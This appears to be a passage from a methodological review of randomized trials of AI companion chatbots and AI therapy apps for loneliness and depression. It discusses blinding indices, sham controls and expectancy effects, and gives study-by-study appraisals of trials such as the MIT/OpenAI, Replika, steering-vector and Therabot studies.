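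Researchers disagree about whether this pattern means blinding succeeded. *Blinding Measured* (Moroz, Freed and colleagues, 2013), which Bang co-authored, found it in 25 of 54 acupuncture trials, counting scores of at least 0.2 in the real group and −0.2 or below in the sham group. Moroz and colleagues consider it a success. Chae, Lee and Enck (2018), in *How Placebo Needles Differ From Placebo Pills?*, consider it a failure, because sham patients who wrongly believe they are getting real acupuncture will have higher hopes. They contrast acupuncture with psychiatric drug trials, where the scores are closer to zero.

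Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, offer a way to resolve much of this disagreement. They take the share of the treatment group who think they have the real treatment and subtract the share of the sham group who think so. If the two shares are equal, blinding has worked, even if nearly everyone thinks they have the real treatment. Where people could answer "don't know", they divide those answers equally between the two guesses. In the example, this counts 80% of the companion group and 70% of the sham group as guessing that they have the real treatment, a difference of 0.10. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22.

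This difference always equals the average of the two Bang scores, so it is easy to work out for published results.

| Source of the guesses | Real group | Sham group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cancer patients (Enblom and colleagues) | 0.72 | −0.60 | 0.06 |
| 54 acupuncture trials (Moroz and colleagues) | 0.34 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Placebo-needle trials (Chae and colleagues) | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
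| Psychiatric drug trials (Chae and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |

By this measure, acupuncture trials and pill trials conceal the treatment about equally well, although averages across many trials are only a rough guide. Unlike patients in pill trials, acupuncture patients in both groups tend to believe they have the real treatment. Chae and colleagues may be right that this belief increases the placebo response. If it does so equally in both groups, it doesn't favor either one, but it may leave less room for the real needles to add any benefit.

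Suppose that believing they have the real companion lowers users' UCLA loneliness scores by 3 points. In the example, the share who believe this is 10 percentage points higher in the companion group, which would create a false advantage of 0.3 points. That is small compared with the companion's 2-point advantage over the sham in the invented loneliness trial. But if 90% of companion users and only 20% of sham users believed they had the real one, the false advantage would be 2.1 points, enough to make an ingredient that did nothing appear to work.

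The "don't know" option is a problem because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues describe, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. They recommend making everyone guess, but acknowledge that some people may then refuse to answer. Vase and colleagues dropped the option after everyone in their pilot test chose it, and instead asked people how confident they were. A 2026 trial protocol, *Efficacy and exploratory treatment-response modeling of acupuncture for acute migraine*, keeps an "uncertain" option and adds a confidence rating. *Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials* found that only 96 of 609 trials reported checking whether blinding worked.

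### Why late guesses mislead

Even with a perfect sham, people may guess correctly at the end of a trial because the treatment worked. Suppose that after a month, 60 of 100 companion users and 40 of 100 sham users feel better. Everyone who feels better guesses "companion", and everyone else guesses "sham". Each group then has 60 correct guesses and 40 wrong ones, for a Bang score of 0.20. Under Moroz and colleagues' cutoff, both groups would count as unblinded, although nobody had noticed anything wrong with the sham.

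Enblom and colleagues found that patients who thought the treatment had helped were more likely to believe that the needles had gone in, but whether they had felt nauseous made no difference to that belief. Thinking they had been helped may have led patients to believe the needles had gone in, or the belief may have made them think they had been helped.

Guesses can also change during a trial. In *Acupuncture for patients with mild cognitive impairment*, a pilot trial with 15 people per group, the score rose from 0.73 at the start to 1.00 at week 12 in the real group and fell from −0.27 to −0.50 in the sham group. Both groups had become more convinced that they were getting real acupuncture, so the real group's final score doesn't by itself show that patients had learned to recognize the needles.

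Petroff and colleagues recommend asking participants to guess their group before the treatment has had time to work, but late enough for them to have noticed any clues. With a chatbot, there may be no ideal moment. After one conversation, users don't yet know whether it remembers them, and by the third week they may feel less lonely. It would help to ask several times and to have users explain their guesses. "It forgot my sister's name" suggests that the user noticed a flaw in the sham, while "I've been sleeping better" suggests that they based their guess on an improvement.

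Asked why they think they received the real companion, many users would probably say something like "It understood me." Feeling understood can reveal the companion, but it is also the benefit the companion is supposed to provide, so asking at a better time can't separate the two.

### Measuring hope

Researchers usually measure expectations with the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, which has six questions. Three are about credibility, such as how logical the treatment seems and whether the person would recommend it to a friend. The other three are about expectancy, or how much the person thinks or feels they will improve. Researchers can convert each answer to a scale from 1 to 9, which gives each part a total between 3 and 27. The two totals can differ, since someone may find CBT exercises logical and still doubt that they will help.

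In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo Mental Health*, Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) used this questionnaire to test whether an app could raise people's expectations. For 20 days, 132 healthy people, mostly psychology students in Basel, watched a two-minute video on their phones. It showed a green picture on some days and played a supposedly inaudible sound on others. The researchers told one group that green light and such sounds affect brain regions involved in unpleasant emotions. A second group took selfies before and after the video, and the app displayed a fake analysis of their faces showing that their mood had improved. A third group got both messages, and a fourth got neither.

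Credibility and expectancy scores fell in every group. Across all participants, the median credibility score dropped from 16 before the program to 9 on day 20, and the median expectancy score from 11 to 7. Scores fell least among people who had received both messages and people who had received neither, so the messages had no clear benefit. Stalujanis and colleagues suspect that the program was too long and monotonous and that the messages were too weak.

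A dull sham chatbot could lose its users' confidence in the same way, even if both groups began with equal expectations. Stalujanis and colleagues suggest giving everyone an inert program until its placebo effect has worn off, then introducing the real one. This could backfire with a companion, because people who had spent two weeks with a boring chatbot might be unusually pleased with its replacement.

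### Changing what people are told

Researchers can test how participants' expectations of benefit affect outcomes by randomly varying those expectations instead of only measuring them. One design varies both what participants are told and which treatment they get, so that every combination occurs.

| | Told it is the real companion | Told it is a sham |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets the companion** | Ingredient and hope | Ingredient, little hope |
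| **Gets the sham** | Hope | Neither |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the ingredient, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the belief. The top right cell is the fourth group that the invented loneliness trial lacked. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in the ingredient's effect between the columns as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size.

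Telling participants what to expect works well in acupuncture trials. In *Effect of acupuncture and instruction on physiological recovery from maximal exercise*, 47 of 48 participants believed what the researchers had told them, whichever treatment they received. Those told they were getting real acupuncture were more likely to say it had sped up their recovery, although all the groups reported feeling about equally recovered. The review of expectancy studies describes a larger trial by Suarez-Almazor and colleagues in 527 people with knee arthritis. Acupuncturists told some patients "I think this will work for you" and told others that it might or might not. The optimistic message reduced reported pain with both real and sham needles, and the type of needle made no difference.

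Chatbot users would be harder to mislead about which version they have. Someone having a fluent, sympathetic conversation is unlikely to believe that it is a sham, and no introduction can make stock replies seem advanced. Giving everyone the same chatbot and varying only the description of it is more practical.

In a 2023 experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied what 310 people believed about an AI for mental health support. They told some participants that the AI had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had no motives. People who saw the AI as caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These beliefs mattered more when the AI was GPT-3, a large language model, than when it was a version of ELIZA. If the same is true in trials, high expectations will improve results more for a real companion than for a crude sham, so subtracting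 the sham group's result won't remove all of their effect. But participants rated the AI after a short conversation, and the experiment didn't measure outcomes such as loneliness a month later. The main result also compares people by the motives they perceived rather than the motives they were told about, so a good conversation may have led some of them both to see the AI as caring and to rate it highly.

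Labels have a similar effect. In the study of AI-written messages that Blease describes, Yin and colleagues (2024) varied the true and stated authors independently to separate the quality of the words from the effect of the label. Rubin and colleagues (2025) kept the words constant across nine experiments with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to humans, and people rated those as more empathetic and supportive. People gave the "human" replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped write them, so researchers who vary a label should also ask whether people believed it.

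These experiments show that people's beliefs can change how supported they feel by the same words. They don't show that feeling more supported relieves loneliness, and participants in a companion trial would all know they were talking to an AI.

Boot and colleagues suggest misleading participants so that the control group expects more improvement than the treatment group. If the treatment group still improves more, higher expectations can't be the reason. Chatbot researchers could avoid lying by using two truthful introductions, one emphasizing that many users report feeling less lonely and the other that nobody yet knows whether companions help. Gruszka, Burger and Jensen (2019), in *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps*, point out that an app can choose and deliver such messages at random after a participant's last contact with staff, so staff can't reinforce the message through their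 manner.

### Adjusting for expectation afterward

If companion users end up more hopeful than sham users, researchers may try to correct for this by comparing only people with similar expectancy scores. They can safely adjust for scores from before random assignment, but this won't remove the effect of any hopes the companion raised later. Adjusting for later scores can hide a real benefit.

Suppose again that the sham is perfect and that, by the second week, 60 of 100 companion users and 40 of 100 sham users feel better. Feeling better raises those users' expectations of their chatbot. By the end of the trial, they have improved by an average of 8 points on the loneliness scale, and everyone else has improved by an average of 2.

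| Expectation in week 2 | Companion group | Sham group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 people, 8 points | 40 people, 8 points | 0 |
| Low | 40 people, 2 points | 60 people, 2 points | 0 |
| Everyone | 5.6 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 |

The companion helped by 1.2 points on average, but it seems to have had no effect when people with equal expectations are compared. The early benefit raised people's expectations, so adjusting for expectations also removed the benefit from the estimate.

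Adjusting for expectations measured during the trial can also undo the benefit of random assignment. People who are still hopeful after two weeks of dull replies from a sham may be natural optimists, or something else in their lives may have gone well. Comparing them with ordinary companion users would make the companion look worse than it is. An imprecise questionnaire can cause the opposite error, because adjusting for its scores removes only part of the effect of hope, and the rest is counted as an effect of the ingredient being tested.

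Measuring expectancy right after the first conversation, before loneliness has had much time to change, would reduce but not eliminate these problems, since a good first conversation can both raise hopes and help. According to the review of expectancy studies, the questions may also change what people expect, and asking them just before the outcome questionnaire may make the two sets of answers agree more closely. Randomly assigned introductions avoid reverse causation, because feeling better in week two can't affect which introduction someone read on the first day.

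## What randomized trials of companion chatbots can and cannot show

Lonely people are more likely to look for a companion, so a survey showing that chatbot users are lonely can't show whether the chatbot contributed to their loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported feeling more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

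Surveys that follow people over time also lose participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 responded again about a year later. They corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about how the other 743 were doing.

Random assignment deals with the first problem, but it doesn't prevent dropout, and it leaves open which part of the experience made the difference.

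### Fifteen minutes with a companion

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran several experiments. In the first, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with "Jessie", a friendly companion built on GPT-3, and others chatted with the same program but were told it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device. Before and after the activity, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

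| Activity | People analyzed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion group did 11.7 points better on loneliness than the control group, who sat alone without a phone for 15 minutes, but almost 5 of those points came from the control group getting lonelier. Sitting alone like this is unpleasant, and few lonely people would choose it over a chatbot.

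De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did, and better than YouTube. They base the claim about YouTube on a significant fall in loneliness in the companion group and a nonsignificant one in the YouTube group, but this doesn't show that the two groups differed significantly. Calculated from the published averages and test statistics, the companion's advantage over YouTube was about 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 8. The comparison with a human partner is just as imprecise, since the data would fit an advantage of 6 or 7 points for either one.

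The researchers also didn't analyze quite the same groups they had randomized. Of 601 recruits, 305 failed a comprehension check, most because they misunderstood a confusing question, although the results were similar when the researchers ignored that question. A bigger problem is that only 37% of the people given the disguised companion believed it was human, and the researchers dropped the rest. They also moved people into this group if no human partner turned up within a minute. The extra 3 points for the disguised companion are therefore weak evidence about the effect of believing that one is talking to a person.

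Unusually, this experiment measured expectations, by asking participants beforehand to predict how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterward on a scale from 0 to 100. They predicted 43.6 for the companion, 45.1 for YouTube and 36.3 for a human partner, and later reported 34.5, 36.8 and 32.9. Expectations for the companion and YouTube were about equal, which Boot and colleagues require before attributing a difference in outcomes to the treatment. This makes YouTube the fairest of the non-chat controls, and the companion's advantage over it is uncertain.

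The companion also did better than its users had predicted. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that people underestimate companions. It also makes a placebo effect based on users' initial hopes less likely, but hope can grow during a pleasant conversation, and a prediction made beforehand would not reflect that.

A later experiment came closer to using a sham. The researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The companion was caring and friendly. The general assistant helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses. The third converted units, did basic arithmetic, corrected grammar and declined everything else.

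| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard (0 to 100) | Rated performance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited version | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion beat the assistant by 0.38 standard deviations and the limited version by 0.50. All three groups spent 15 minutes typing to the same underlying model, so neither the time nor the novelty of using a chatbot can explain these differences. The assistant produced about a quarter of the companion's effect, whereas the sham version of Rejoyn produced 80% of the real app's effect.

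Part of the reason may be that neither control was presented as a companion. The companion was called Jessie, and users saw "Jessie is writing" while they waited. The other two were called "AI assistant", showed a message about processing the request, and labeled every reply as AI-generated. Spending fifteen minutes with a program that will only discuss grammar and arithmetic is also strange for someone who has just answered questions about loneliness. Participants could easily have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The experiment is good evidence that a warm chatbot makes people say they feel less lonely right afterward, but weaker evidence about how much of that effect comes from the warmth itself.

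*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds that neither distraction nor disclosing one's feelings is enough to explain the effect.

### From a session to a week

Brief relief from loneliness has some value, but it wouldn't make much difference to a lonely person's life unless it built up over time. In another of their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The analysis covered the 314 companion users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

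On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it, about 5.5 points below the control group's level. But the control group, who only filled in a short form, also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. That adds up to more than 8 points over the week, which is larger than the fall around a typical conversation. The researchers suggest that daily check-ins may have felt caring. Repeatedly answering the questions could also have lowered the scores, as it did in Anvari and colleagues' experiment.

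The companion group's loneliness before each chat declined no faster than the control group's daily score. A lasting effect from the conversations should have produced a faster decline. De Freitas (2026) accepts this in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describing the relief as acute rather than durable.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion instead of a laboratory one. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games like Wordle and Connections. They measured loneliness with the UCLA scale and social health with an 18-question scale that covers topics such as belonging to a community.

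The games were a thoughtful choice of control. Like the chatbot, they involve typing words alone on a phone or computer, reward users for coming back, and advertise a paid subscription. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done their daily task, and both groups did it about 6.6 days a week. Any difference between the groups therefore can't be explained by a new daily routine or by ten minutes spent on something absorbing.

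Among the 155 people who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly at any point. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have made them want more company or left them unsatisfied, or this may be a chance result among many comparisons.

Guingrich and Graziano didn't match expectations between the groups, since participants could easily tell that Wordle wasn't a companion. This would be a serious flaw in a trial that found a benefit. It matters less here, because people who hope for relief from Replika should report more of it, and these participants didn't. Unmatched expectations would hide a real benefit only if participants had expected the chatbot to harm them.

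A more likely reason the trial could have missed a benefit is that it was small. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also recruited from the general population rather than selecting lonely people, so many participants may not have been lonely enough to improve much. Both groups also had two recorded interviews with one of the researchers about their social lives, which might have helped everyone a little.

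Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with friends and family, and the correlation reached 0.71 by day 21. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to see Replika as human, so this correlation can't show that seeing it that way made it more helpful. The same people also did no better on the social health scale. Word-game players who attributed human qualities to their game also tended to report larger social effects. The game presumably hadn't changed their relationships, so part of the pattern probably reflects how some people answer questionnaires.

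### A chatbot, a stranger or one sentence a day

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students at the University of British Columbia in their first semester, when many students are lonely. For two weeks, one group chatted daily with "Sam", an AI friend the researchers designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three groups used the messaging app Discord.

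Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students reported less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but PsyPost reports that these temporary improvements in mood didn't add up to a sense of belonging. This fits the week-long experiment with Jessie, in which people also felt better after each chat but didn't start the next day any better off than the control group.

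The journal was a weak control. It matched the daily routine but took much less time than a conversation, and students probably expected less from it. Both differences should have favored the chatbot, so the tie is more persuasive than it would be with a stronger one.

Unlike most chatbot trials, this one has evidence of some assay sensitivity, because texting a stranger lowered scores on the UCLA scale in the human group. It could still have missed a smaller benefit from the chatbot. With about 100 students per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

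De Freitas objects to the comparison with human peers because the paired students had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A brief meeting could matter a lot to a new student, who might later run into that person on campus or meet their friends, so the trial can't show that a human's text messages are better than a chatbot's. The meetings don't affect the comparison between the chatbot and the journal, because neither of those groups had met anyone. Memory could affect it, since a companion that remembered earlier conversations might have done better.

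UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) also reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't vary the chance to give support independently of the other differences between a student and a chatbot. They say the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit more from chatbots than students surrounded by potential friends.

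De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group got no app, so expectation and routine could explain some or all of the benefit.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness compared chatbot users only with other chatbot users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice or spoke to one with an engaging voice. Within each format, some discussed personal topics, some impersonal ones and some whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent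 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

People were slightly less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the start. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbots caused this improvement, and people in the Jessie experiment improved over a week without talking to anything. Some of the trial's critics think the improvement should have been the headline finding.

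The randomized part of the trial found no significant differences in effect between the assigned versions, which varied in voice and subject of conversation. With about 327 people using each format, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two formats, so a large effect of voice is unlikely. The first version of the paper reported small differences after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. That adjustment has the same weakness as adjusting for expectations measured during a trial, because an engaging voice may keep people talking longer.

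News reports focused instead on the finding that people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but nobody had assigned them to use it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so long-standing loneliness can't explain much of the link, but events during the month still could. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot every night and finish the month lonelier than they began, even if the conversations had helped.

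Analyzing each person's change in loneliness instead of the final score, as critics have suggested, wouldn't solve the problem, because the breakup would affect the change as well. Critics also point out that participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Such light use makes serious harm less plausible, but it also means that the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

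The same critics propose getting more out of the design by treating the group that discussed impersonal topics as the placebo group. Fang and colleagues had used the open-ended group for comparison, but people in that group could confide in the chatbot, so many of them may have received the ingredient under test. The impersonal group used the same software in the same format but was supposed to avoid confiding.

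An impersonal conversation with an AI would be a good control for testing whether it helps to talk to one about personal matters. It wouldn't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. The impersonal conversation may also have an effect of its own, since an interesting discussion of history can cheer people up.

### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of that kind with twice as many people. They also varied the chatbot's friendliness without changing much else, which makes their trial the closest so far to one with a sham whose dose can be adjusted.

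Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add to a language model or subtract from it while it writes. Their vector controls what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humor, simulated feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. They applied it at five strengths to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. Adding it at full strength made the chatbot warm and sociable, subtracting it at full strength made the chatbot cold and formal, and a strength of zero left the model unchanged. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore its written instructions, but they can't easily override a change to its internal activity. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the chatbot's apparent warmth rose steadily with the vector's strength, and its replies stayed almost equally coherent.

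The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five strengths. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Comparison after four weeks | Emotional health | Social health |
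|---|---|---|
| Warm versions against cold ones | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Emotional topics against politics | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | Not significant |

These differences are measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. Memory made no significant difference to either.

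These results are much more precise than those of the smaller trials. If warmth improved social health at all in this population, the improvement was probably no more than 0.10 standard deviations, half of acupuncture's disputed advantage over sham. Yet people liked the warm versions more, found them more engaging, were sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings or return visits would therefore think the warmth was working.

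Participants found the cold versions about as helpful as the warm ones, so the cold versions avoid a common fault of shams. But like sham acupuncture, they were a weaker dose of the treatment rather than an inert control. They could still discuss someone's problems, and participants came to like them more over the month, so the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points out of 100 to 4.

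People who discussed politics ended with slightly better emotional health than people who discussed their feelings. If confiding were the active ingredient and impersonal conversation a placebo, one would expect the opposite. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or only did less good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had used the chatbot just once. The politics group did better than the single-use group by 0.09 standard deviations, and the emotional group did about the same as the single-use group. This suggests that emotional conversations did less good rather than harm, but because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, the comparison can't establish that or show that discussing politics helped.

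The trial also provides some evidence on blinding. People whose chatbot had memory rated how well it remembered them at 83.6 out of 100, while people whose chatbot had none rated it at 33.0, so users clearly notice forgetting. Even without memory, though, users rated the warm versions about 13 points more personalized than the cold ones. A friendly sham might therefore hide some of its limitations, but it would also contain more of what the trial is supposed to test.

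Most participants hadn't sought out an AI companion. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily. The results apply to a general population talking to a research chatbot on a schedule. People who choose an AI companion because they have nobody else may respond differently.

### Asking people to start

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik report a larger trial with a much simpler control. They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

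People assigned to talk to an AI became lonelier than the control group. They were also less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Natural changes in mood can't explain these differences, because they would have affected both groups.

Hope of relief can't explain the result either, since it would have improved the scores. A nocebo effect might, because many people have read that chatbots make users lonelier, and participants knew they had been asked to use one. Being told to have a personal conversation every day could also lead people to dwell on their problems, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination. Writing in a diary every day might do the same, but the trial had no diary group. The eating and socializing results are harder to attribute to a gloomy mood during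 the survey, although participants reported those themselves too.

This pragmatic trial provides fairly direct evidence of what happens when ordinary adults are encouraged to confide in whatever AI they like. It provides less direct evidence about companions, because participants chose their own tools, presumably including many general assistants, and were following a researcher's request rather than their own wish for company.

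### Asking people to stop

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, took the reverse approach. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group served as the control, because having everyone abstain for some time makes the study's purpose less obvious and may reduce dropout.

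Participants who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (p = 0.028), which is one point on the UCLA scale if its standard deviation is 10. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Those who stopped also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. Their general emotional state didn't change significantly.

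The comparison rules out natural change and most of the effect of answering surveys. It doesn't rule out an effect of expectation, because people who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. Payment also differed, since the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group $5.71. That may be why 26% of the one-day group but only 14% of the two-week group had dropped out by the end. The researchers got similar results when they corrected for this.

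The self-reports call for some caution. Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had stopped for longer reported much less AI use than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Those who had stopped for longer may have cut down on other AI tools, or the smaller sample may have hidden a difference. Some may also have told the researchers what they thought the experiment was meant to achieve, and they could have done the same when asked about loneliness.

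The bigger limitation, for anyone interested in companions, is that these people had mainly used AI for productivity. That was the most frequent use for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. People who gave up ChatGPT mostly lost a source of recipes, product advice and help with work. They could get those from a colleague or a sister, and might have a chat in the process. Someone who gives up a companion loses a source of comfort, and may have nobody else to turn to for it.

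Recruitment probably widened this gap. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude those most attached to it. Their result is therefore compatible with companions making lonely people more lonely, less lonely or neither. It does show that an AI can affect loneliness even when people don't use it for company. This matters for other trials because control participants may be using ChatGPT all day.

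The table sets the main comparisons against four rival explanations. "Any chatbot" means effects that any conversational AI would have, however unfriendly.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Change over time | Time and routine | Expectation | Any chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues: companion or YouTube | Lower after both, difference uncertain | Excluded | Excluded | Partly | Not excluded |
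| De Freitas and colleagues: companion or assistant | Lower right after companion | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Guingrich and Graziano: Replika or word games | No significant difference | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Li and colleagues: chatbot or journal | No significant difference | Excluded | Partly | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Fang and colleagues: assigned versions | No significant difference | Excluded | Excluded | Partly | Excluded |
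| Fang and colleagues: heavy or light use | Higher with heavy use | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cold versions | No significant difference in social health | Excluded | Excluded | Partly | Excluded |
| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI talks or usual habits | Higher with AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Zhao and colleagues: 14 days or one day without AI | Lower after 14 days | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

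## What randomized trials of AI therapy apps can and cannot show

An AI therapy app should be easier to test than an AI companion, because its makers usually name the technique it uses and the symptoms it should relieve. Researchers therefore know what to withhold from a control group. The best-known trial made little use of this advantage, because its control group received no intervention at all.

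### Therabot against a waitlist

Therabot is a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built it by adapting a language model with expert-curated therapy dialogues. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes their trial as the first of a generative therapy chatbot. They randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waitlist. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for another four. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* appraises the trial and gives its results.

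| Outcome | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, waitlist | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Advantage in anxiety (d) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Advantage in weight concerns (d) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth announced that Therabot users' depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average. That figure compares the users with themselves before the trial. People on the waitlist improved 43% as much as Therabot users by week 4 and 53% as much by week 8, so around half of the improvement would probably have happened without the app.

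The remaining 3.5 points are still a substantial benefit, about 0.6 standard deviations, and only seven people dropped out. Comparison with a waitlist doesn't show what produced the benefit. Users might have felt better because of the CBT techniques, because something answered them every day, or because they had high hopes for AI. By Tong and colleagues' rough figures, sham groups do about 0.2 standard deviations better than waitlist groups, which would account for about a third of Therabot's advantage. But those figures come from digital therapies in general, and people who volunteer for a trial of an AI therapist may expect more from it than people in other digital therapy trials expect from theirs.

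Staff attention is less likely to explain the improvement, since the researchers planned equal contact with both groups where possible. Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Twenty-eight interventions among 106 users can't account for much of the average improvement. But the trial tested Therabot under human supervision, and an unsupervised version might be less safe.

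Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. If that bond relieves depression, a chatbot without CBT might have relieved it nearly as much.

AI therapy does not always outperform a waitlist. *Anna vs. Judith* reports a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, one based on CBT and one psychodynamic (concerned with the unconscious causes of distress). General anxiety, a secondary outcome, fell by 0.71 standard deviations in the psychodynamic group, but by the end of treatment that group was only 0.12 standard deviations ahead of the waitlist, a difference that chance could easily explain.

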